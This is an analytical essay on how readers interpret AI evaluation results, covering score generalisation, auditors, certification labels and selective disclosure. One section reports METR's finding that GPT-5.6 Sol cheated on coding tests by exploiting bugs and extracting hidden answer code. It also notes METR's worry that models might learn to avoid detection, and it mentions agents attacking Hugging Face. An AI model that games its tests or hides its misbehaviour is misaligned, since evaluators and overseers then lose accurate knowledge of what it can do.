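In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected the model to help far more than it did. Both errors could come from believing that a model needs something close to real practical skill to get a high score. Someone who believes this will expect high scores to come late, and will expect a model that gets them to be a great practical help. This is only a guess, because the evidence is a few questions put to different groups of people. It does fit *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which describes how models can give people a large amount of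 biological information but have a small, uncertain effect on whether anyone can carry out the whole process. An expert who has learned from both mistakes should expect the next high score sooner and raise her estimate of the danger by less when it comes.

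## What do readers conclude from a single score?

Readers of a test result usually want to know about something the test didn't cover. The forecasters who expected AI to help novices in the laboratory may have inferred this from a model's score on a written virology test. Several experiments have measured how people make such inferences, though with school mathematics, quiz questions and diagrams instead of safety evaluations.

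### Easy failures and hard successes

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a new pupil is strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A strong pupil is therefore six times as likely as a weak one to get a hard question right (a likelihood ratio of 6), but only about 1.2 times as likely to get an easy one right. A weak pupil is ten times as likely as a strong one to get an easy question wrong, but only about twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. The teacher should pay most attention to right answers on hard questions and wrong answers on easy ones.

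In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge AI in the same way. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a question barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

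How hard people found a question hardly affected whether ChatGPT answered it correctly. Participants who did not know this gave ChatGPT, on average, about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest. A separate group made the same predictions for a random person, and their estimates fell from about 85% to 30%. People therefore expected human difficulty to matter about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person.

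Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether ChatGPT had got one question right, and participants then revised their estimate of how likely it was to get a different, hard question right. The researchers measured difficulty as the percentage of people who got a question wrong. In their regression, a right answer to a question that 87% of people got wrong raised estimates by about 13 points more than a right answer to one that 7% got wrong. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a wrong answer to a hard one.

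Surprising successes therefore distorted estimates more than surprising failures did. This could matter for safety because alarming results often involve a model doing something people find hard. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard question, so they may have reacted strongly to success on another hard question partly because the two were alike.

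People understandably start with the wrong assumption about a system they barely know. A second experiment gave 117 participants the chance to correct it. They made 60 choices between giving a question to a person and giving it to an AI, and after each choice they learned whether the answer was right. People got 78% of the grade-school questions right and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was to give the grade-school questions to people and the high-school questions to the AI.

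When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented the same AI as a black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. Treating an AI as a person seems to make it harder to learn that its strengths follow a different pattern. But the 73% comes from a second attempt. In an earlier sample of 309 people, presenting the AI as a black box also reduced the number who chose it for everything, but didn't help more people find the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux thought those participants had misjudged which questions people find hard, so they labelled the two sets by school level and recruited a new sample of 117. Choosing the AI for both sets also led to only about one extra wrong answer in 20.

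Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a bank of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half of the parents saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw odder mistakes, such as advice on baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds about equally useless.

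Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the odd mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When the researchers offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it, though these were only about 6 and 15 people. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stronger reaction was a mistake, because Dewey makes both kinds of error in the same way. Parents would have to know how Dewey works to realise this.

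A newer experiment found much less of this effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower participants' questionnaire ratings of AI's usefulness more than errors on complex ones, so the bias may affect what people say about AI more than what they pay for it.

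Bids also fell only slightly as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five. Someone who took those error rates at face value would have valued an attempt at 45 cents in the first case and 25 cents in the second. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they had reason to expect more failures than they had seen. Even so, the small drop resembles the under-reaction to strong evidence in the card experiments.

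### From one answer to the next

Mathematics questions differ mainly in difficulty, whereas a reader of a system card may have to judge whether a result in chemistry is informative about hacking. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied inferences from one subject to another in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 benchmark tasks.

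For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. That is often sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers then looked for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. The model's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

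A more capable model can be less useful if people generalise wrongly from what they see it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second would score higher on a mathematics benchmark. But someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with single-variable problems too, and get wrong answers. Someone using the first model would use it only for arithmetic and get correct answers.

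The researchers then compared the answers of eight real models with what their small model predicted people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. It came last if users required 99% confidence, because a good answer to one question led people to expect too much on others. The gap was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scoring 0.392 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, and the human beliefs were themselves predictions. All eight models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the warning that a higher score can encourage people to rely on a model where it fails.

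People may make similar inferences about a model's choices, which alignment tests examine. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a user. Their average predictions were closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. If readers treat alignment results in the same way, they may see a model behave decently in one scenario and assume it would act as a decent person would in others.

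A single failure can mislead readers too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that fails a test with a child who fails because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair, as when the people get instructions and practice rounds and the model gets neither.

### How practitioners used benchmarks

People who work with models every day seem warier of single scores. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, including policy analysts, researchers and product staff. They were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. Academic researchers generally also considered benchmarks a suitable measure of progress.

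Interviewees in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, including some benchmarks their own organisations had developed for a specific task. They complained that the benchmarks had vague goals or didn't resemble real use. Some built their own tests or turned to other kinds of evaluation.

Hardy and colleagues found that a low score could stop an organisation from using a model, while a high score didn't guarantee that it would. This is a reasonable rule for a company choosing a product, because if it wrongly rejects a good model, it can buy another. But treating a low score as decisive would serve an official badly when she reads a test of dangerous abilities. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but it may only mean that the evaluators failed to elicit the ability.

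The researchers interviewed nineteen people, some of whom they found through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't establish how common these views were among policy staff. The interviews also predate most of the models and disclosure laws that officials deal with in 2026.

Researchers are often less careful in print than the practitioners were in conversation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly treat a benchmark score as the ability itself, the mistake Jo and Wilson warned against. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists inferring competence in a whole occupation from a narrow benchmark as a common mistake. It adds that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training. If it has, its score is weak evidence even of ability in the subject the benchmark is named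 for.

### How qualifications drop out

*Frontier Lag* audits 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts contain conclusions about "AI" as a category, although the papers tested particular models.

Readers who turn to the full text for the missing details often won't find them. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the test. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Switching it off can make a model look much less capable, but only 21.2% of the papers on such models state in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% state it in the abstract.

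The audit illustrates the consequences with an invented clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both decides that language models can't diagnose patients.

The reader's conclusion is reasonable given what she read, but she treats the result as stronger evidence than it is. A small, old model would probably fail whether or not the best current models can diagnose patients, so its failure is weak evidence about them. She can't allow for this if neither the abstract nor the headline names the model. In a safety evaluation, the same omission could make a dangerous ability look years away. The title of the laboratory trial of AI help for novices helps prevent this mistake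 by including "Mid-2025".

It is less certain how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones. The median paper used a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways, but the difference is large enough to make the 10.45-point figure doubtful.

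The audit examined the claims in papers and included no survey of what doctors or officials concluded from an abstract. It also can't show that a newer model would have passed the tests that older ones failed.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different scores. METR measured the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, not the 80% rate used in the forecasting survey. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. It should complete a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

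METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
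|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If the aim is to measure ability, using the usual rule amounts to assuming that Sol couldn't have completed those tasks honestly, and using the opposite rule amounts to assuming that it could. The truth is probably in between. Leaving the attempts out isn't a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times the bottom. A reader prone to variance neglect would still give the 71-hour estimate too much weight.

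METR (2026) did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. These conclusions were based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Someone who looked only at the time horizon would have missed this evidence.

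Readers could also misjudge which model is safest if they rank models by how often testers caught them cheating. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect the cheating rate. METR was also partly reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of misbehaviour and would probably catch more serious tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

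News reports repeated both ends of the range, and these three kept some form of METR's warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and described the performance figures as barely usable. R&D World gave all three estimates, the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours and METR's statement that none was robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) mentioned the scoring problem in its headline and explained that a time horizon is not how long a model can run continuously.

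Transformer first gave the 11.3-hour figure, which METR's normal rule produces, and used it to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The figure's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so Sol could be well behind or well ahead of a model with a similar score, and the figure can't support a close ranking. Transformer also described 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks, which is easier to picture, but METR considers 270 hours far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

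These technology publications probably kept the warning because it was the main story. A model that cheats on a test makes a better headline than a wide confidence interval, and METR had put all three estimates and its doubts about them in one paragraph. Readers of technology publications may also expect more detail than readers of a general newspaper.

Readers can misunderstand less dramatic results even when the number is copied correctly. METR's report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, led with a range of 75 to 350 minutes and put the single estimate, 2 hours 42 minutes, in brackets. When METR later estimated a horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, the website AIgazine reported the single figure and explained that the model could complete half of the tested assignments "within that window". This confuses the time a person needs with the time the model needs, and a 50% success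 rate on tasks of one length with a 50% success rate on the whole test. Someone who relied on that explanation would think METR had timed the model, and might take a longer horizon in the next report as a sign that models were getting slower.

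## Does it matter to readers who ran the test?

A reader who can't tell whether METR measured a time horizon properly can still ask who works at METR and who pays for it. This is often sensible, because an evaluator that stands to gain from a particular result may run a less accurate test. But readers may also trust a result only because it's labeled "independently audited", or reject it because they dislike the evaluator's associates. Several surveys and experiments have measured how much an auditor or a label matters to people, though the AI studies have mostly left out what the audit found.

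### Self-audits and outside audits

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, defines a first-party audit as one that a company conducts on its own products. A second-party audit usually checks that a supplier has kept to a contract, for example when a public body wants to know whether a system it is buying is biased. A third-party audit is conducted by an ostensibly independent body, usually following standards set in advance.

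The company often hires and pays the auditor, so some people would not count such an audit as external oversight at all. Outsiders with no contract or job at the company are more independent, but they may not have direct access to what they want to examine, such as an unreleased model.

The public seems to care at least about whether the company or an outsider ran the test. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, firms gained from having performed audits, but people valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The conference abstract gives no figures for either effect. The result fits research from several industries, cited by Brundage and colleagues, in which audits consistently made an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting alone.

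### What a certification label adds

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. For each use, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real label whose auditors check 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and the fair treatment of users, and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

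With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively. Trust in the high-stakes uses with the label was still lower than trust in the low-stakes uses without it.

Some of this increase may come from the survey's design. No comparison group rated the AI twice without hearing about a label. Between the two sets of ratings, 71% of participants also said, when asked, that they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label. Someone who has just said this may feel inconsistent giving the same rating as before.

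The label also gave little information about how well the AI worked. Only 55% of participants agreed that it addressed their concerns. Scharowski and colleagues had separately interviewed 12 people, some of whom warned that a label without a measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, covered what they had expected. Another interviewee called all four headings "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Interviewees also wanted the auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certify.

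*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), which reports three further studies, also found that a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Labels that displayed principles of trustworthy AI increased both further. After seeing labelled systems, people trusted unlabelled ones less. Trusting them less could be reasonable if any safe company can easily get a label, but it would be unfair to a company whose auditor hasn't finished yet.

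These results give some reason to worry that people respond to the label and ignore the audit behind it. A company has to fix any problems the auditors find before it can get the Digital Trust Label, so customers see the same label whether the auditors found one fault or thirty. How much a label should raise trust depends on how often an untrustworthy system would get one, and customers rarely know that. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of people and organisations that work on AI audits, warns that without clear standards, claims to have audited an AI system are hard to verify, whoever did the audit. If customers can't tell a strict audit from a lax one, companies have little reason to pay for a strict one.

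None of these AI studies is known to have varied both the auditor and the audit's result. Scharowski and colleagues varied neither. The abstracts of *Beyond Black Boxes* and of the experiment with 3,002 people mention no comparison between audits that found serious faults and audits that didn't.

A better experiment would show some people a model that passed a safety test and others a model that failed. It would attribute each result at random to the developer, a nonprofit or a government institute, and record what everyone believed beforehand. If people trusted a model just as much when a nonprofit failed it as when a nonprofit passed it, they would be responding only to the evaluator's name and not to the result.

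### What election audits suggest

Researchers have run something closer to this experiment on election audits, in which officials or contractors recheck a sample of ballots after the vote. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023), a working draft, surveyed 2,000 Americans. Each respondent read about three pairs of imaginary counties and chose, from each pair, the one whose election results gave them more confidence. The researchers varied six features of the audits and elections at random to estimate how much each one affects their choice, a design called a conjoint experiment.

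The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a respondent chose a county.

| Feature of the audit or election | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly, not kept private | +22 | +23 | +24 |
| Results given to the media, not kept private | +18 | +17 | +19 |
| 10% of ballots checked, not 1% | +15 | +18 | +12 |
| Outside contractor, not local officials | +3 | +12 | −5 |
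| Count off by 100 ballots, not 0 | +1 | +7 | −4 |
| Republican winner, not Democratic | −2 | +15 | −14 |

How the county ran the audit and published the results mattered most. The choice of auditor made little difference overall, but only because Republicans and Democrats reacted in opposite ways. The number of errors barely mattered.

Publication raised respondents' confidence even though it gave them no more information about the count. They saw the number of errors even for counties that had kept their results private. They may have taken publication as a sign of honesty, or reasoned that other people could check published results. An AI company might likewise gain trust by publishing a long system card that few people read.

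Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters much more than what it finds, unless the errors are exceptionally large. Their own survey gives a reason to doubt part of this. Respondents in the conjoint experiment didn't know how many people had voted or how close the race was, so they couldn't tell whether an error of 100 ballots was trivial or decisive. In a separate question, the researchers told respondents that Candidate A had won by 1,000 votes and that an audit had changed the count by 10, 100 or 500. Confidence was slightly lower with a change of 100 than with a change of 10, and the drop was three times as large with a change of 500. People did respond to the finding when they had something to compare it with, but readers of AI results often don't, for example when a system card gives a score without saying what score would be dangerous.

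A third experiment tested whether people gain confidence just from hearing that an audit took place. Some respondents learned only that a Democrat had won a presidential race. Others also learned that audits had left the outcome unchanged, but this had no detectable effect on their confidence that the right candidate had won. Confidence rose slightly when the researchers added that one state's total had been off by 0.02%, and by almost the same amount when they said 1%, an error 50 times as large. Respondents were probably relying on the assurance that the winner hadn't changed.

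News of an audit alone had no effect, so these results don't support the simplest version of the worry about labels. But they suggest people may accept an auditor's overall verdict and pay little attention to the size of the faults the audit found. That is reasonable if the auditor is competent and the verdict answers the reader's question. An election audit can establish whether the right candidate won, but an AI evaluation rarely has such a clear question to answer.

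Republicans were also 7 points more likely to choose a county whose count was off by 100 ballots than one with no errors. This could be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons. It could also be sensible, because most Republicans in the survey thought that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, and someone who believes this has reason to doubt an audit that finds no errors. Similarly, a person convinced that a model is dangerous may respond to a clean test result by trusting the evaluator less. Researchers therefore can't measure the evaluator's effect just by asking readers who have already seen a result whether they trust the evaluator.

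### Whom people say they trust

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. The same share supported making companies disclose their safety test results. Asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals mainly benefited the companies and 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

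People are less sure who should do the checking. Verasight also asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. When asked about safety disagreements in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% wanted the companies to have it. As Verasight reports them, neither question offered an independent evaluator as an option. Brundage and colleagues cite other polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to testing by the government itself, so the government's lead over Anthropic doesn't mean it is the public's first choice.

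*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that RAND, a research organisation, ran in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or more out of 10, and 48% answered 10. The survey also asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. Among those who named some kind of organisation, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

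However, the most popular single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrusted every option. The list also included no independent nonprofit, so anyone who wanted one in charge had no other answer to choose. And a person might trust a public-private partnership to run an AI system but want someone else to test it.

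These are stated preferences, and they may be a poor guide to how people react to an actual result. In the Swiss survey, 81% of participants said they preferred an AI with a label to one without, yet the label raised their ratings by less than 10 points. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the kind of error an AI made affected what people said about it more than what they would pay to use it. Someone who tells a pollster that only outsiders should test AI may still believe a company's press release. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same result from a company and from an outside tester, and compare how much each changes their beliefs.

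### The dispute over evaluators in 2026

Which AI evaluators to trust became a political question in the United States in 2026. The White House wanted AI companies to find ways to police themselves, which left open who would check their work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from September, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

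Critics also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. METR was a prominent target partly because it had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

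METR has said it takes no funding from the companies that develop the most advanced models. A spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

These are reasonable replies, but they don't answer every objection. Christiano didn't hold the board seat during the investigation, as the spokesperson pointed out, but a reader who worries about family ties in general would also want to know who steps aside when such a tie exists. Refusing the companies' money removes one motive for leniency, but METR still needs their permission to see unreleased models and has accepted free use of models from several of them. A company could punish an unwelcome report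 by offering less access next time. Experience at an AI company probably makes someone better at finding faults in its models, but it could also make her more sympathetic to former colleagues.

The alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, but evaluators with paying clients depend on them for income. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have a strong reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them. Curi reported that some people thought such reviews unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

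Independence also doesn't guarantee a good test, because an outsider can still ask the wrong questions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title about the companies' promises to let evaluators in. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary from prompt to prompt. His firm sells evaluations, so he has an interest in criticizing other people's, but anyone can check his complaint by looking at what a given evaluation measured.

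### Telling doubts about accuracy from political loyalty

Readers' reasons for doubting an evaluator should usually affect which of its results they doubt. If METR softened its findings to keep its access, readers should distrust its reassuring results and take its alarming ones especially seriously. If its staff exaggerated dangers because they expected a catastrophe, readers should do the reverse. METR's critics have suggested both biases. Its published results include an alarming one, that AI agents inside companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and a reassuring one, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's closeness to the companies is a poor reason to dismiss the first conclusion, and its staff's belief in AI catastrophe is a poor reason to dismiss the second. Rejecting both requires a criticism that applies to both, such as bad methods.

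The same reasoning applies to developers' own tests. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered a reader's estimate of danger from 10% to 2.4%. If a developer ran that test and its staff explained away half of the flags, whether or not the model was dangerous, a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 6.6%. A flag that the staff didn't explain away should still raise her estimate as much as before. So a reader who distrusts developers should discount their clean results much more than the flags they report.

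Who reports bad news can also be informative. *Maintaining Public Trust*, a study of how nonprofessional investors react when companies correct their published accounts, found more trust when the independent auditor had initiated the correction than when a regulator had. The investors may have reasoned that the normal checks worked if the auditor found the mistake, but may have failed if a regulator had to step in. Readers of AI results could reason the same way when they learn whether a developer, an evaluator or an outsider first reported a fault.

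An evaluator's membership in a movement is much weaker evidence about a test. It could still matter, because people who share beliefs may test for the same dangers and interpret ambiguous results in the same way. But readers can often check for this by looking at which tests the evaluator ran and whether other evaluators got similar results. A critic who has no view about what the evaluator got wrong, and would accept the same finding from someone on her own side, is probably objecting to the evaluator's politics rather than the test.

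Researchers could measure this difference by attributing the same test to evaluators with different affiliations and asking readers how often each evaluator would miss a dangerous model and how often it would wrongly flag a harmless one. If readers expected the same error rates from two evaluators but still changed their beliefs less after a result from one of them, doubts about accuracy couldn't explain the gap.

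The election experiment suggests that auditors can quickly become political symbols. Jaffe and colleagues trace the partisan split over outside contractors to two reviews of the 2020 presidential election. In Arizona, the Republican-controlled legislature hired the company Cyber Ninjas, and in Wisconsin, the Republican speaker of the state assembly hired Michael Gableman, a former judge. Democrats attacked the Arizona review as partisan. The survey referred only to an "outside contractor", without naming one, but respondents from the two parties still reacted in opposite ways. After reading about Arizona, some Democrats may have had a fair reason to expect such audits to be less accurate, but they were applying that expectation to every contractor, including those uninvolved in either review.

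There is less sign of such a split over AI so far. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research was having unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists were less political. The panel ended before the attacks on METR, and Verasight ran its poll about three months before Axios reported them, so neither shows whether the term "independent evaluator" has since begun to divide people as "outside contractor" did.

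## What do readers infer from results that are missing?

AI developers choose much of what goes into a system card and leave out a lot, so even a reader who trusts the evaluator has to consider the tests that weren't reported. In economists' idealised models, a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result if readers are sceptical enough. In experiments, though, many people fail to account for evidence they know is missing.

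### Why hiding a bad result shouldn't pay

The economists Grossman (1981, *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality*) and Milgrom (1981, *Good news and bad news*) developed the theory of voluntary disclosure, which concerns people such as sellers, who know how good their product is and can prove it if they want to.

Suppose four AI developers have models with safety levels from 1 (least safe) to 4 (safest). Each developer has tested its model and can publish the result for free. Readers know this, but not which model has which level. Every developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

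Suppose four developers have models at safety levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 4 the safest, and readers know these levels but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume that each model is average, at 2.5. The developer at level 4 therefore gains by publishing. The other three now average 2, so the developer at level 3 gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer at level 2 also publishes. Only the developer at level 1 is still silent, and readers can work out its level from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and it reveals every result without any law requiring disclosure.

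### Where AI safety results depart from the theory

Unravelling can stop early if publishing is costly. Suppose the cost to a developer is equivalent to readers rating it 0.6 of a level lower. A level 2 developer would end up with 1.4 if it published and 1.5 if it didn't, so it stays silent. Readers should then rate a silent developer at 1.5.

It can also stop if readers don't know whether a result exists. Suppose half of all developers, safe and unsafe alike, never ran the test. Developers at levels 1 and 2 who ran it can then withhold their results and pass as untested, so readers should estimate a silent developer's level at about 2.2.

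In both cases readers are still right on average. They go wrong if many of them treat silence as uninformative and estimate every silent developer's level at 2.5. The developer at level 2 would still gain by publishing if 40% of readers did this, but would do better to stay silent if 70% did.

| What changes | Tested developers who stay silent | True average of all silent developers | What readers think on average |
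|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Level 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Publishing costs 0.6 of a level | Levels 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half never ran the test | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 70% of readers ignore silence | Levels 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The theory that readers should assume the worst about missing results fits AI safety evaluations poorly. Developers can have other reasons not to publish, such as the risk that some details could help attackers. A reader who finds no biology tests in a system card often can't tell whether the developer skipped the tests or withheld the results. Suspicion is more justified if the developer had promised to run the tests or had published results from the same tests for its previous model.

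The theory also assumes that readers can check what a developer publishes. If a developer at level 1 could claim to be at level 4 without anyone noticing, readers would learn no more from its claim than from its silence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reviewed what 13 AI companies publish about their main models. It found that companies disclose many evaluations but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let third-party evaluators test a model before release.

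Finally, regulators and customers may disagree about which results are good, whereas in the theory everyone agrees. A developer that withholds a hacking score may be hiding a high score from regulators or a low one from customers, so even a sceptical reader may not know whether to raise or lower her estimate of the model's hacking ability.

### People who overlook what they can't see

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple game. Senders had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to receivers. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

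The amount senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. This suggests that senders withheld results deliberately, and they seem to have understood that receivers would not penalize them for it. Readers of system cards have less chance to learn than these receivers did, because they seldom find out what a withheld test showed.

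In that game, receivers had to work out why a sender might keep quiet. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed this difficulty by having a computer select the evidence using a rule that participants knew. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added numbers from the other side only when it needed them to show at least three.

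Seventy-four participants saw only this selection. The 38 in the comparison group also saw a stand-in for each missing number, which was 70 if the number was below 100 and 130 if it was above. Each stand-in was the average of the possible values on that side of 100, so the other participants could have worked it out themselves.

In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Both missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate was 70 for each and 110 for the average of all six. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would answer 130. The median answer was 110 in the comparison group and 120 among those who saw only the selected numbers.

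Across all eight tasks, people who saw only the selection gave answers that were, on average, about halfway between the correct answer and the answer that ignores the missing numbers. These mistakes cut their expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33. But few individuals consistently gave answers in between. About half of the participants used a reasonably consistent method, and 87% of these either answered correctly or ignored the missing numbers completely. Participants in the experiment with the scripted AI assistant were similarly split, though the average doesn't show it.

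Participants might have remembered the missing numbers but found it too hard to correct for them. Enke's further experiments suggest that many never thought of them:

- When the computer chose at random which numbers to show, participants only had to assume that each missing number was average. Many still used only the numbers they could see.
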